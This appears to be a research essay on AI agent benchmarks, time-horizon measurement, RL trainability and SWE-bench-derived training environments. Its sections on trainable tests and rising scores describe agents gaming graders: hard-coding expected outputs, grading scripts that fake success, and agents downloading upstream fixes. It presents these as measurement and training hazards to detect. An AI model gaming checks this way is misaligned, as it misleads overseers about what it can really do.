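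When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, up from 4.17% for the previous published leader. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That figure is less certain than the others. The Scale Labs leaderboard gives the same scores as the article for the next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 (21.25%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.83%), but it puts them at the top and omits Fable 5.2.

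The July results also show why the evaluators are human. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a client who opened it would notice at once.

The Center for AI Safety had built an AI judge meant to open the files and inspect them in this way, and had adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, however, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A developer could use such a judge to find out which of two models is better, but its acceptance rate would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much freelance work AI can do.

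The projects are not a fair sample of remote work. The benchmark's creators chose projects whose results evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so design, video and audio are common. As in GDPval, the agent receives a complete brief and submits its work once. Brand and Burnham think this setup is more realistic for freelance projects than for office jobs, because a freelancer usually needs to know less about the client's business.

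*TheAgentCompany*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, tries to add the missing workplace setting. It has 175 tasks set in a simulated software company, where the agent uses internal websites and can message colleagues played by language models. Some tasks require it to ask a colleague for information. Programs, sometimes with help from a language model, check the agent's work at several points and give partial credit. The best agent fully completed 24% of the tasks at release and about 30% in results published in 2025. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

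Unrelated files can make a task harder too. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, Mercor's set of banking, consulting and law tasks, in which the relevant documents are hidden among duplicates and other clients' papers. Experts take about 2 hours on its tasks, compared with 7 hours on GDPval's, yet in February 2026 the best score was 30%, against 74% on GDPval. The unrelated files may explain part of that difference. But Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and the two tests count success differently, so the scores don't show how large that part is.

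### How METR measures a time horizon

METR combines an agent's results on many tasks into one number, the time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the agent may be much faster or slower.

METR first finds a human time for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to do it and timing the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on each task several times and records how often it succeeds. Next, it fits a curve that relates success to human time. In its simplest form the curve is

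chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the task's human time and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

Ord used estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, which imply that k is about 1. The curve then gives the model a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

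To find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If the agent completes nearly every task in the set, that length lies beyond the data, and one or two of the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR had reached this limit by May 2026, when its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR could therefore give only a lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours.

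An agent with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person two working days. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and an automatic grader usually scores them. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that, if anything, success rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could not transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A freelancer in another field therefore cannot use a horizon measured on software tasks to predict which projects AI could take over.

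### Which gaps have narrowed

A large part of the gap on freelance projects came from testing older models. The projects and the human standard stayed the same while the best score rose from 2.5% to at least 21%, and perhaps 41%. Some of the improvement came from how the evaluators ran the models. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work before delivery. Brand and Burnham note that the original runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer limit and better software, so newer models probably account for most of the rise.

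The slowdown among experienced developers has probably disappeared too, though METR could not measure the size of the change. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

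METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

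People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been. That trial is a good reason to discount the survey's numbers, but not to dismiss the improvement.

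Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours from the finished code, so the result shows that people are producing more code, but not how much the code is worth.

Human review has become a bigger obstacle in at least one company, because AI increased the number of code changes faster than the number of reviewers grew. Better models might need less checking, but a company would first have to find out whether it can trust them. The studies of pull requests and releases measure code quality only indirectly, so they cannot show whether that trust is justified.

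There is less evidence about missing context, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent a complete brief and one chance to deliver. The work clients pay for is also changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reported that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. A fixed set of past projects cannot reflect such changes, so an agent could match freelancers on all 240 projects while clients pay people for different ones.

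## What makes a test trainable

A whole-task test can be more informative about risk or paid work than a component-skill test without being harder to train on. Whether it is harder depends on what a developer needs from a task during training, and most of those needs show up in a single step of RL.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer has a model try eight times to repair the shop's sales program, starting from the same files each time. A model generates its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Two repair the faulty line, and six fail. The grader scores each pass 1 and each failure 0.

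The developer then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The resulting number is the attempt's advantage. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The training software then changes the model's weights slightly to make the model more likely to produce the text of the passing attempts and less likely to produce that of the failing ones.

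This is crude because every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when a solution goes wrong only in its last step, the good steps are penalized too. The developer relies on many attempts, since good steps should appear more often in those that pass.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid for eight attempts and the model has learned nothing from them. The same happens if all eight pass. If the model's chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is

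1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls this a task's "learnability". The table applies the formula to groups of 8 and 64 attempts.

| Model's success rate on the task | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

People who build training tasks aim for the middle of this range. Barber and Denain got answers from 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell environments. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. By the formula, a task with a 70% pass rate gives a signal as often as one with a 30% pass rate, so the reason for discarding it is probably that the model has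 little left to learn from it.

It is less clear how much a developer gains by selecting tasks this way. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discarded every group of answers that was all right or all wrong and drew new problems until the batch was full. This step raised its model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained two small models on problems they predicted each model would solve about half the time. The models gained only 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points for the same amount of generated text, and doubling the initial learning rate achieved nearly as much.

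A task the model never solves is a bigger problem, but developers have methods for dealing with it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder problems more attempts, which helps if the success rate is low but not zero. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) extracts lessons from a task even when all eight attempts at it failed.

### What training requires of a test

Developers repeat this step on a large scale. Reflection AI, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. People could not have graded them all, so the grading has to be automatic.

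The workspace also has to be resettable, because attempts can be compared only if they start from the same place. Software is easy to reset. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on SWE-bench with each attempt in a separate container (a disposable copy of the computer) without internet access. The laboratory trial is much harder to reset because a novice cannot unlearn sterile technique.

Each attempt must also be cheap enough to repeat. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that a difficult task would soon cost about $7.50 per attempt. At 64 attempts per training run, that is $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and was arguing that developers should pay more for them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so 64 attempts would cost about $10,800. At $168 each,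 Beam's 100 million attempts would have cost $16.8 billion. But a developer could train on a few hundred tasks this expensive, with 64 attempts at each, for a few million dollars, a small amount compared with the more than $1 billion Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

Developers want many similar tasks because a model that keeps practising the same twenty may memorise the solutions. For Beam, Reflection AI collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million.

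Finally, the grader must be hard to cheat, because RL reinforces whatever passes. If the agent writes the shop's three known totals into the code and the grader accepts it, the model learns to do this more often. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality. Reflection AI built an agent to get full marks on terminal tasks without solving them properly, and removed every task on which it succeeded. But *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that a growing market puts pressure on people to ship tasks quickly, often without thoroughly trying to break the grader.

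By this standard, a multiple-choice exam is a poor training task. If a model knows nothing and guesses among four answers, eight attempts will include both right and wrong answers about 90% of the time. That mix produces a training signal, but the signal rewards luck. GRPO also gives each success more weight when successes are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the weight is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, or 2.6 for one lucky success in eight attempts. Reflection AI removed yes/no and multiple-choice questions from its mathematics and science tasks because they can teach a model to guess instead of working out the answer.

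A test's scope doesn't determine whether it has these properties. Testing whether someone handles living cells properly covers only a component skill, but it requires a laboratory, fresh cells and an expert to watch. Repairing the shop's accounts is a whole task that a program can reset and grade in seconds.

Narrow tests have some advantages for training. Attempts are shorter, so they take less compute, and a weak model succeeds more often at one step than at a long sequence. But the higher success rate can become a disadvantage as the model improves. If a model succeeds at 95% of steps, only 34% of groups of eight attempts at a single step contain both successes and failures. For a task made of 32 such steps, which the model completes 19% of the time, more than 80% of groups do. Once a model has nearly mastered the components, it may learn more from the whole task.

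### Does ease of training follow ease of checking?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei argued for a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Some tasks take far less work to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But testing whether a new diet is healthy takes years longer than proposing it.

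He lists five conditions that make a test trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. A tester can help meet these conditions by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which leaves few such benchmarks to compare with the others. He also offers no measurements showing that the relation is proportional, so it is safer to treat the law as a tendency.

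Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test of making a million dollars meets several of Wei's conditions well. Anyone can check a bank balance in seconds, and a larger profit is a better result. But one attempt could take months, the developer cannot return the market to its original state, and luck would affect the outcome. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy accounts for the first two problems by requiring an environment to be efficient and resettable as well as rewardable. A simulated shop has all three properties and is still a whole task, although an agent might learn tricks that work only on the simulated customers.

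A network attack is easy to check too, since a program can detect whether the agent reached its target. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. Training it there with only a pass-or-fail grade would probably have taught it nothing, however good the grader was. Wei limits his law to tasks that are possible to solve, but a task can be possible in principle and still far beyond the model being trained.

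Training improves the part of the work that someone has checked, and the rest may or may not improve with it. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but in Wei's view any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson cannot see whether it stores passwords safely, however, and SWE-bench's tests similarly missed faults that maintainers found.

Developers also train on work that has no agreed right answer. *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) lists graders for such work, including a language model that judges overall quality and a checklist of criteria. Reflection AI included professional knowledge work in Beam's training. These graders are easier to fool than an answer key, but they let developers train on many tasks that Wei's conditions seem to exclude.

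Despite these exceptions, Wei's argument seems broadly right, and it counts against the premise that whole-task tests are harder to train on than component-skill tests. How easily developers can train on a test depends on how easily someone can check the outcome, not on how many steps lead to it. A tester could make a test less trainable by choosing an outcome that only experts can judge. This would also make more work for the tester, but much less than for the developer, because an evaluation may need a few dozen verdicts and a training run may need millions.

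### What the 2023 call would have given up

Open Philanthropy named four properties it would give up to get construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. Each of the four helps with training or is close to something that does.

| What helps training | Position in the 2023 call |
|---|---|
| Automatic grading | Could give up: people could score attempts using their judgment |
| A resettable workspace | Could partly give up: results could vary between runs, for example because the agent deals with people |
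| Low cost per attempt | Could give up: a task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| Many similar tasks | Could give up: ten or twenty tasks would be enough |
| Intermediate success rates | Wanted, through a range of easy and hard tasks |
| A grader that is hard to cheat | On neither list, though construct validity depends on it |

A test that made all four sacrifices would be a poor training environment. With human graders, twenty tasks and a cost of $1,000 per attempt, eight attempts at each task would cost $160,000 before grading, and the model would have only twenty problems to learn from. The call therefore gives some support to the idea that whole-task tests are hard to train on. But the difficulty would come from the expense, the human grading and the small number of tasks, which the funder accepted for the sake of realism. It said it would prefer a benchmark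 without these drawbacks, other things being equal.

A developer can get around some of these obstacles. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the software workspace with a language model that predicts what each command would return, and uses another to predict whether the finished patch would pass. A developer without a reliable grader can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good attempts. Barber and Denain explain that one good attempt is enough for this, whereas RL needs several attempts with different results. Even a test with human graders could supply such examples if the developer obtained the passing attempts.

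In its call, Open Philanthropy said it wanted a continuous scale, which would weaken this protection. It suggested giving partial credit, building smaller tasks from the steps of hard ones, and starting the agent from a partly completed task. All three would give evaluators earlier warning, but would also make it easier to train a model that still rarely completes the whole task.

If an agent has a 30% chance of getting through each of a task's three stages, it completes the task 2.7% of the time. With pass-or-fail grading, about 20% of groups of eight attempts then include both passes and failures. If the grader instead gives a point for each stage completed, scores differ within about 94% of groups. Starting the agent at the third stage also gives mixed results in about 94% of groups, even with pass-or-fail grading. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through mathematics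 problems by giving it the opening part of a correct solution. A longer opening usually makes the problem easier, so its length works as a "difficulty dial".

Partial credit doesn't always improve training. Singh and colleagues scored the steps of mathematical solutions by having the model continue from each of several points and counting how often it reached the right answer. After the same number of updates, this method did 1.5 points better than scoring only the final answer. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated, and for the same amount of text the method ended 14.3 points behind. A benchmark with ready-made checkpoints avoids most of this extra generation, because its designers have already decided how much each stage counts. The experiment therefore shows this drawback only for one way of producing partial scores, and only in small models solving mathematics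 problems.

Partial credit can also train an agent to get better at the steps of a task without completing it. An agent that earns points for researching a target and writing an email may improve at both without ever obtaining the password. For programming-competition problems, Reflection AI gave Beam no partial credit, rewarding it only if the program passed every test.

Open Philanthropy worried about creating optimization targets, but its 2025 call listed fine-grained or continuous grading as a bonus, along with feedback from automatic graders or from performance on subtasks. An evaluator could reduce this conflict by recording partial scores and keeping the checkpoints private, since the warning depends on the scores but training would require the grader.

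### Four ways to use a test

Saying that developers "train on" a test can mean several things, and the protections against them differ.

The most direct way to train for a test is to train on its items, which causes contamination. Keeping the items secret is a good defence. If the test is public, developers have to filter its items out of their training data. Reflection AI split each text into overlapping seven-character sequences and rejected training tasks that shared at least 80% of these with a test item. It acknowledges that this can miss paraphrases and translations.

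Keeping test items secret helps much less when a developer trains on new items built the same way. The DAPO team collected about 17,000 competition problems. Inspired by AIME, it had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number that a program could easily check. This required only AIME's format. A model trained this way may also learn real mathematics, so a higher score can be partly or wholly deserved.

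A developer can also leave a test out of training and use it to choose between models. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) saved several versions of a model during training, picked the best performer and reported its accuracy. Reflection AI used test scores to choose the mixture of texts for one stage of Beam's training.

Choosing a model version by its score favours lucky versions as well as good ones. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions, each with a 50% chance of passing any task. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average on a test of 100 tasks, and about 67% on a test of 20. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tests with few tasks, which would hinder training but make this problem worse. High costs and human graders also offer little protection, because comparing ten models takes ten evaluations rather than millions of attempts.

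Advertising a score doesn't change the model, but it gives developers a reason to do the other three. The DAPO paper, for example, reports its AIME result in the abstract. Developers have less of this incentive when they run a test privately to decide on safeguards, even if its tasks would make excellent training material.

Scores can also rise when developers train on other tasks. Reflection AI tracked Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, for more than half of the model's RL run. The score rose from 50.1 to 57.9, although training in that period included no search or browsing tasks.

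## How SWE-bench became a source of training environments

Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench around tasks that existing models would fail but whose solutions would be easy to verify. Software suited this goal because a program can check a patch by running the project's tests. This automatic check also makes such tasks easy to train on. By March 2026, several research groups had used the same method, or variations on it, to build tens of thousands of training tasks.

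### From a finished repair to a task

Every SWE-bench task starts as a repair a programmer has already made. Suppose the shop's sales program were a public project on GitHub. A user reports that the daily totals are too low. A programmer submits a pull request that corrects the faulty line and adds a test to check that three sales of $10 add up to $30.

To turn this into a task, a benchmark builder takes the code from before the repair and splits the pull request in two. The corrected line becomes the reference solution, and the new test becomes part of the grader. The agent receives only the old code and the user's report. The test must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, or it could not show whether an agent has fixed the fault.

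Such a grader can catch fairly subtle mistakes. In one task, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted part of its output wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the error.

Jimenez and colleagues expected people to train on tasks like these. Alongside the benchmark, they released a training set of 19,008 examples from 37 other projects and called it essential for advancing open models. To get so many examples, they dropped the requirement that each change include tests, and they did not build workspaces where the code would run. A model could therefore imitate the human solutions, but a developer had no automatic way to check whether a different solution worked.

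The SWE-bench team used about 10,000 of the shorter examples to train SWE-Llama, a pair of models based on Meta's CodeLlama. When the larger model received the files that the human solution had edited, it resolved 91 issues, compared with 110 for Claude 2. When a search program chose the files, the model resolved 0.7% of issues, compared with 1.96% for Claude 2. The team suspected that this was because every file in the training examples needed editing, so the model had not been trained to leave files unchanged.

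### Building the missing workspaces

To run a project's tests, someone has to install the software it depended on when the issue was written, often in outdated versions. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025), Pan, Wang and colleagues did this for 2,438 tasks, first released in December 2024. They used SWE-bench's own script to extract 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, but built workspaces for only 11 projects, which still took about 200 hours of human work. Later teams automated more of the process.

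*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a human-written issue. SWE-bench's method cannot use the many code changes that have no issue report. For R2E-Gym, a language model read each change and the tests that failed before it, then wrote the bug report a user might have written. If a change came without tests, the team generated them automatically. This produced 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 came from projects outside SWE-bench and could safely be used for training.

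In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), a team that included four of SWE-bench's seven authors, first set up one workspace per project and then broke the working code in many ways, instead of looking for old faults and rebuilding a workspace for each. Sometimes a language model rewrote a function badly or undid an old improvement, and sometimes a simple program deleted a condition or swapped an operator. A change was usable as a task if it made previously passing tests fail.

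The team made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, or less than 3 cents per task, and about 20 hours of one author's time. The $1,360 covered written bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) returned to real issues and automated the installation. A language model reads a project's documentation, drafts up to three sets of installation instructions, and uses any error messages to correct them. The instructions worked for at least one task in 31% of projects, and the method yielded 21,336 tasks.

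Nobody could check that many tasks by hand, so Badertdinov's team trained a model to help sort them for use in training. They trained it on human judgments of more than 3,800 examples, collected for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had created that benchmark because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). The model agreed with people 79% of the time on whether an issue was clear, but only 67% of the time on whether the tests were right.

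OpenSWE was the largest fully open collection of this kind when it appeared in March 2026. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how cooperating agents built it. One agent explores the project, another builds the workspace, and a third writes the grading script. A fourth studies the test results, returns faulty work for correction, and looks for grading scripts that report success without really running the tests.

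The agents produced 45,320 working environments from 572,114 pull requests in about two weeks on 64 machines. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. The team spent another $576,000 to have a model attempt the tasks and to choose which attempts to use for training.

The table compares models with 32 billion weights on SWE-bench Verified. The teacher is the model whose successful attempts the smaller model learned to imitate. Fu and colleagues trained the models in the last two rows.

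| Training tasks | Runnable tasks | Teacher | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | GLM-4.7 | 50.2% |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | GLM-4.7 | 62.4% |

In the first three rows, the model scored about 7% before training. (Pan and colleagues advertise gains of up to 19 points, but the largest gain from training in their main results is 13.6.) A larger model, with 72 billion weights, reached 66.0% after training on OpenSWE.

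Better tasks account for only part of the rise from row to row. The teachers also improved, and the number of successful attempts grew from 491 for SWE-Gym to about 13,000 for OpenSWE. When Yang and colleagues used only 500 attempts, to match earlier work, their model scored 28.2%, about 8 points above SWE-Gym's model and less than one point above R2E-Gym's. The last two rows are easier to compare because they share a teacher and an untrained model. OpenSWE leads by 12 points there, but by less than 3 for the 72-billion-weight models.

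### Do artificial faults train as well as real ones?

If they do, a developer hardly needs GitHub issues, because any working project with a decent set of tests can supply hundreds of tasks. Jain and colleagues tested this by training one model on 400 successful attempts at real issues and another on 400 attempts at tasks with artificial descriptions. The first model resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second resolved 27.8%.

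Yang's team trained a small model on code broken in different ways. The model learned about equally well from undone improvements (9.2%), badly rewritten functions (8.8%) and mechanical changes (8.6%), but less well from bugs that a language model had deliberately inserted (5.7%). The undone improvements look most like SWE-bench tasks, but their lead over the next two methods is well within the margin of error.

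*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) contradicts Yang's comparison, in which SWE-smith did better than SWE-Gym at the same number of attempts. In the paper's comparison, SWE-smith's tasks trained a model slightly less well than SWE-Gym's, although SWE-smith has about twenty times as many. The paper argues that real data are inherently more effective, and its own large set of real tasks raised a different model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

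The disagreement may be due to details such as the teacher model or which tasks each team sampled. But neither side found artificial tasks useless, so developers would still have plenty to train on even if an evaluator kept every real issue secret.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

All the models in the table learned by imitating a teacher model's attempts, which developers selected using the tests. This method requires a teacher that can already do much of the work, so it is best at helping weaker models catch up. SWE-smith's student scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 58.2% with the same agent software.

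These results show that models can learn a realistic task from examples of it. They are weaker evidence that the tasks can improve the most capable models, which have nothing better to imitate and so must learn from their own attempts.

Early efforts at this went badly. Pan and colleagues had their trained model attempt the SWE-Gym tasks itself, then added its 868 successful attempts to the teachers' 491 as training data. The model's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Results were slightly better with agent software that leads the model through fixed stages. Over two rounds of practice, a small model improved from 7% to 10%, but a larger one gained less than a percentage point. Unlike the RL step, the method only trained the model to copy successes and did not push it away from its failures. Pan's team thought that a better method or a stronger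 starting model might work.

Later results suggest they were right. Fu and colleagues list SWE-Master, another 32-billion-weight model, at 57.8% without RL and 61.4% with it. The 3.6-point gain is modest compared with the gains from imitation, but the model was already far better than anything Pan's team had trained, and RL can continue after the teacher's examples run out.

Developers can do some RL even without runnable workspaces. In SWE-RL, researchers rewarded a model based on Llama 3 when the text of its patch resembled the human patch. The model reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, though with 500 attempts at each task and tests to help choose among them. Comparing text is a crude way to grade code, since a correct patch may look very different from the one the project accepted. But the result means that SWE-bench's original training set, which had no workspaces, was more useful for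 RL than it looked in 2023.

The companies with the most capable models have published much less about their training tasks. Fu and colleagues describe industrial collections as large but opaque, with unreleased infrastructure. The reports they cite include one on DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open-weight model, and one on SWE-Universe, whose title describes scaling "real-world verifiable environments to millions". Company researchers also helped write some of the open papers. SWE-Gym had two co-authors at Apple, and SWE-smith had one on Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes the models that most of these groups trained.

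This doesn't show how much any particular company trains on tasks like SWE-bench's. But OpenSWE cost less than $1.5 million in total, which the largest developers could easily afford, so they have probably built something similar for themselves.

### Why a score can rise

A model can score higher on SWE-bench because it has memorised some of the tasks, practised on similar ones, or become more capable in general. In principle, an evaluator can estimate how much each contributes. Suppose a model scores 40% on SWE-bench Verified, 40% on new tasks built the same way, and 40% on quite different kinds of programming work. After further training, it scores 70%, 60% and 45%, respectively.

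General improvement would then explain about 5 points of the 30-point gain, since the model improved by that much on unfamiliar work. Practice on similar tasks would explain another 15, the additional gain on fresh tasks. The remaining 10 points appear only on the published tasks, so they probably come from memory. This breakdown assumes that the three sets are equally hard and would benefit equally from general improvement, which is rarely quite true.

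#### Memorised tasks

Jimenez's original experiments showed little sign of memorisation. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of issues whose repairs dated from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. If it had been recalling repairs from its training data, it should have done much worse on the later issues.

SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, however, so later models may have trained on its tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues kept collecting new issues and made a second benchmark from 294 of them. They ran every model with the same simple agent software, then compared the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified. They concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores, although the new tasks come from different projects and could simply be harder.

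OpenAI went further in a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and judged that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500) had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that wrote a correct patch for every issue could still fail many of these tasks, so a score close to 100% would be a reason to suspect that a model knew what the tests expected.

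An agent can also look up the answer. A project's current code contains the repair, and an agent with internet access may be able to download it with one command. Fu's team discarded every attempt that used the usual command for this, so that its models would not learn to do it.

Models cannot have learned the benchmark's answers from most of the derived training sets. Pan's and Jain's teams trained only on projects outside SWE-bench, and Yang's team left all 12 SWE-bench projects out of its main collection. The models may have seen the answers before this training, but they scored only about 7% at that point. Fu and colleagues describe a weaker precaution. They removed the tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, so their models could still have practised on other tasks from the same projects.

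#### Practice on similar tasks

One of Yang's experiments suggests that a model can do much better on a project after practising on it. SymPy, a program for algebra, is one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. The team took a version of its code from just before 2022, broke it in many ways, and trained the model on 700 successful repairs. They then tested the model on SymPy issues from 2022 onwards, so the training code could not contain the answers. The model's score rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, while its general performance fell slightly. The gain amounts to only about two of the test's 22 tasks, but a smaller model improved by a similar amount.

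An engineer who spends months on one project also gets better at that project, and nobody would call it cheating. But someone who reads a score of 42% as the success rate to expect on their own company's code would be disappointed.

Developers can also tailor the software around the model to SWE-bench. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that people often develop and adjust their agents on parts of the benchmark, which can raise scores there more than elsewhere. Pan's team noticed that models consistently did worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench. They thought the causes might include this overfitting and the greater difficulty of some SWE-Gym projects.

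Some of what models learn from practice is useful well beyond SWE-bench. The larger of Pan's models got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified before training and 23.8% after. Not getting stuck helps with almost any long task, so practice on similar tasks can't be sharply separated from general improvement.

#### General improvement

Fu and colleagues tested their models on subjects unrelated to software repair. The table gives the results before and after training on OpenSWE.

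| Test | 32-billion-weight model | 72-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 61.4% → 90.5% | 66.8% → 76.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0% → 66.2% | 60.4% → 72.6% |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 18.5% → 23.3% | 20.3% → 25.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 83.6% → 83.6% | 86.4% → 87.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 59.1% → 60.5% | 74.3% → 77.1% |

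They suggest that debugging teaches a model to plan and to break problems into steps, which also helps with mathematics and science. Scores on factual recall, which does not require these skills, barely moved.

The pattern fits their explanation, but imitating GLM-4.7, a much more polished model, on almost any difficult subject might also have improved the models' mathematics. The models they started from had been through basic training on text and little else, and such models are often bad at following instructions or working through a problem before answering. The training material was thousands of long attempts by GLM-4.7.

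After training, the smaller model scored 14 points higher than the larger one on the programming exercises, although it was worse at repairing real software. Programming ability alone doesn't easily explain this result, which may partly reflect how each model lays out its answers.

Fu's comparison with untrained models cannot show whether the software tasks themselves caused the gains in mathematics and science, so this transfer is plausible but not established. A fair test would train one copy of a model on GLM-4.7's software repairs and another on an equal amount of GLM-4.7's work in some other field. If the first copy did better at mathematics, the difference could be attributed to the software tasks.

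Outsiders can use new tasks to estimate how much of a closed model's score comes from memory. It is much harder for them to separate the effects of practice from general improvement, because they would need to know what the company had trained the model on.

### Who paid for the conversion

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's first call for agent benchmarks, so the call cannot have prompted it. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, acknowledge support from the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle. SWE-Gym also has no apparent connection with AI safety funding. Pan and colleagues, who created it, thank the American military research agency DARPA for partial support of two authors and a cloud company for computing time.

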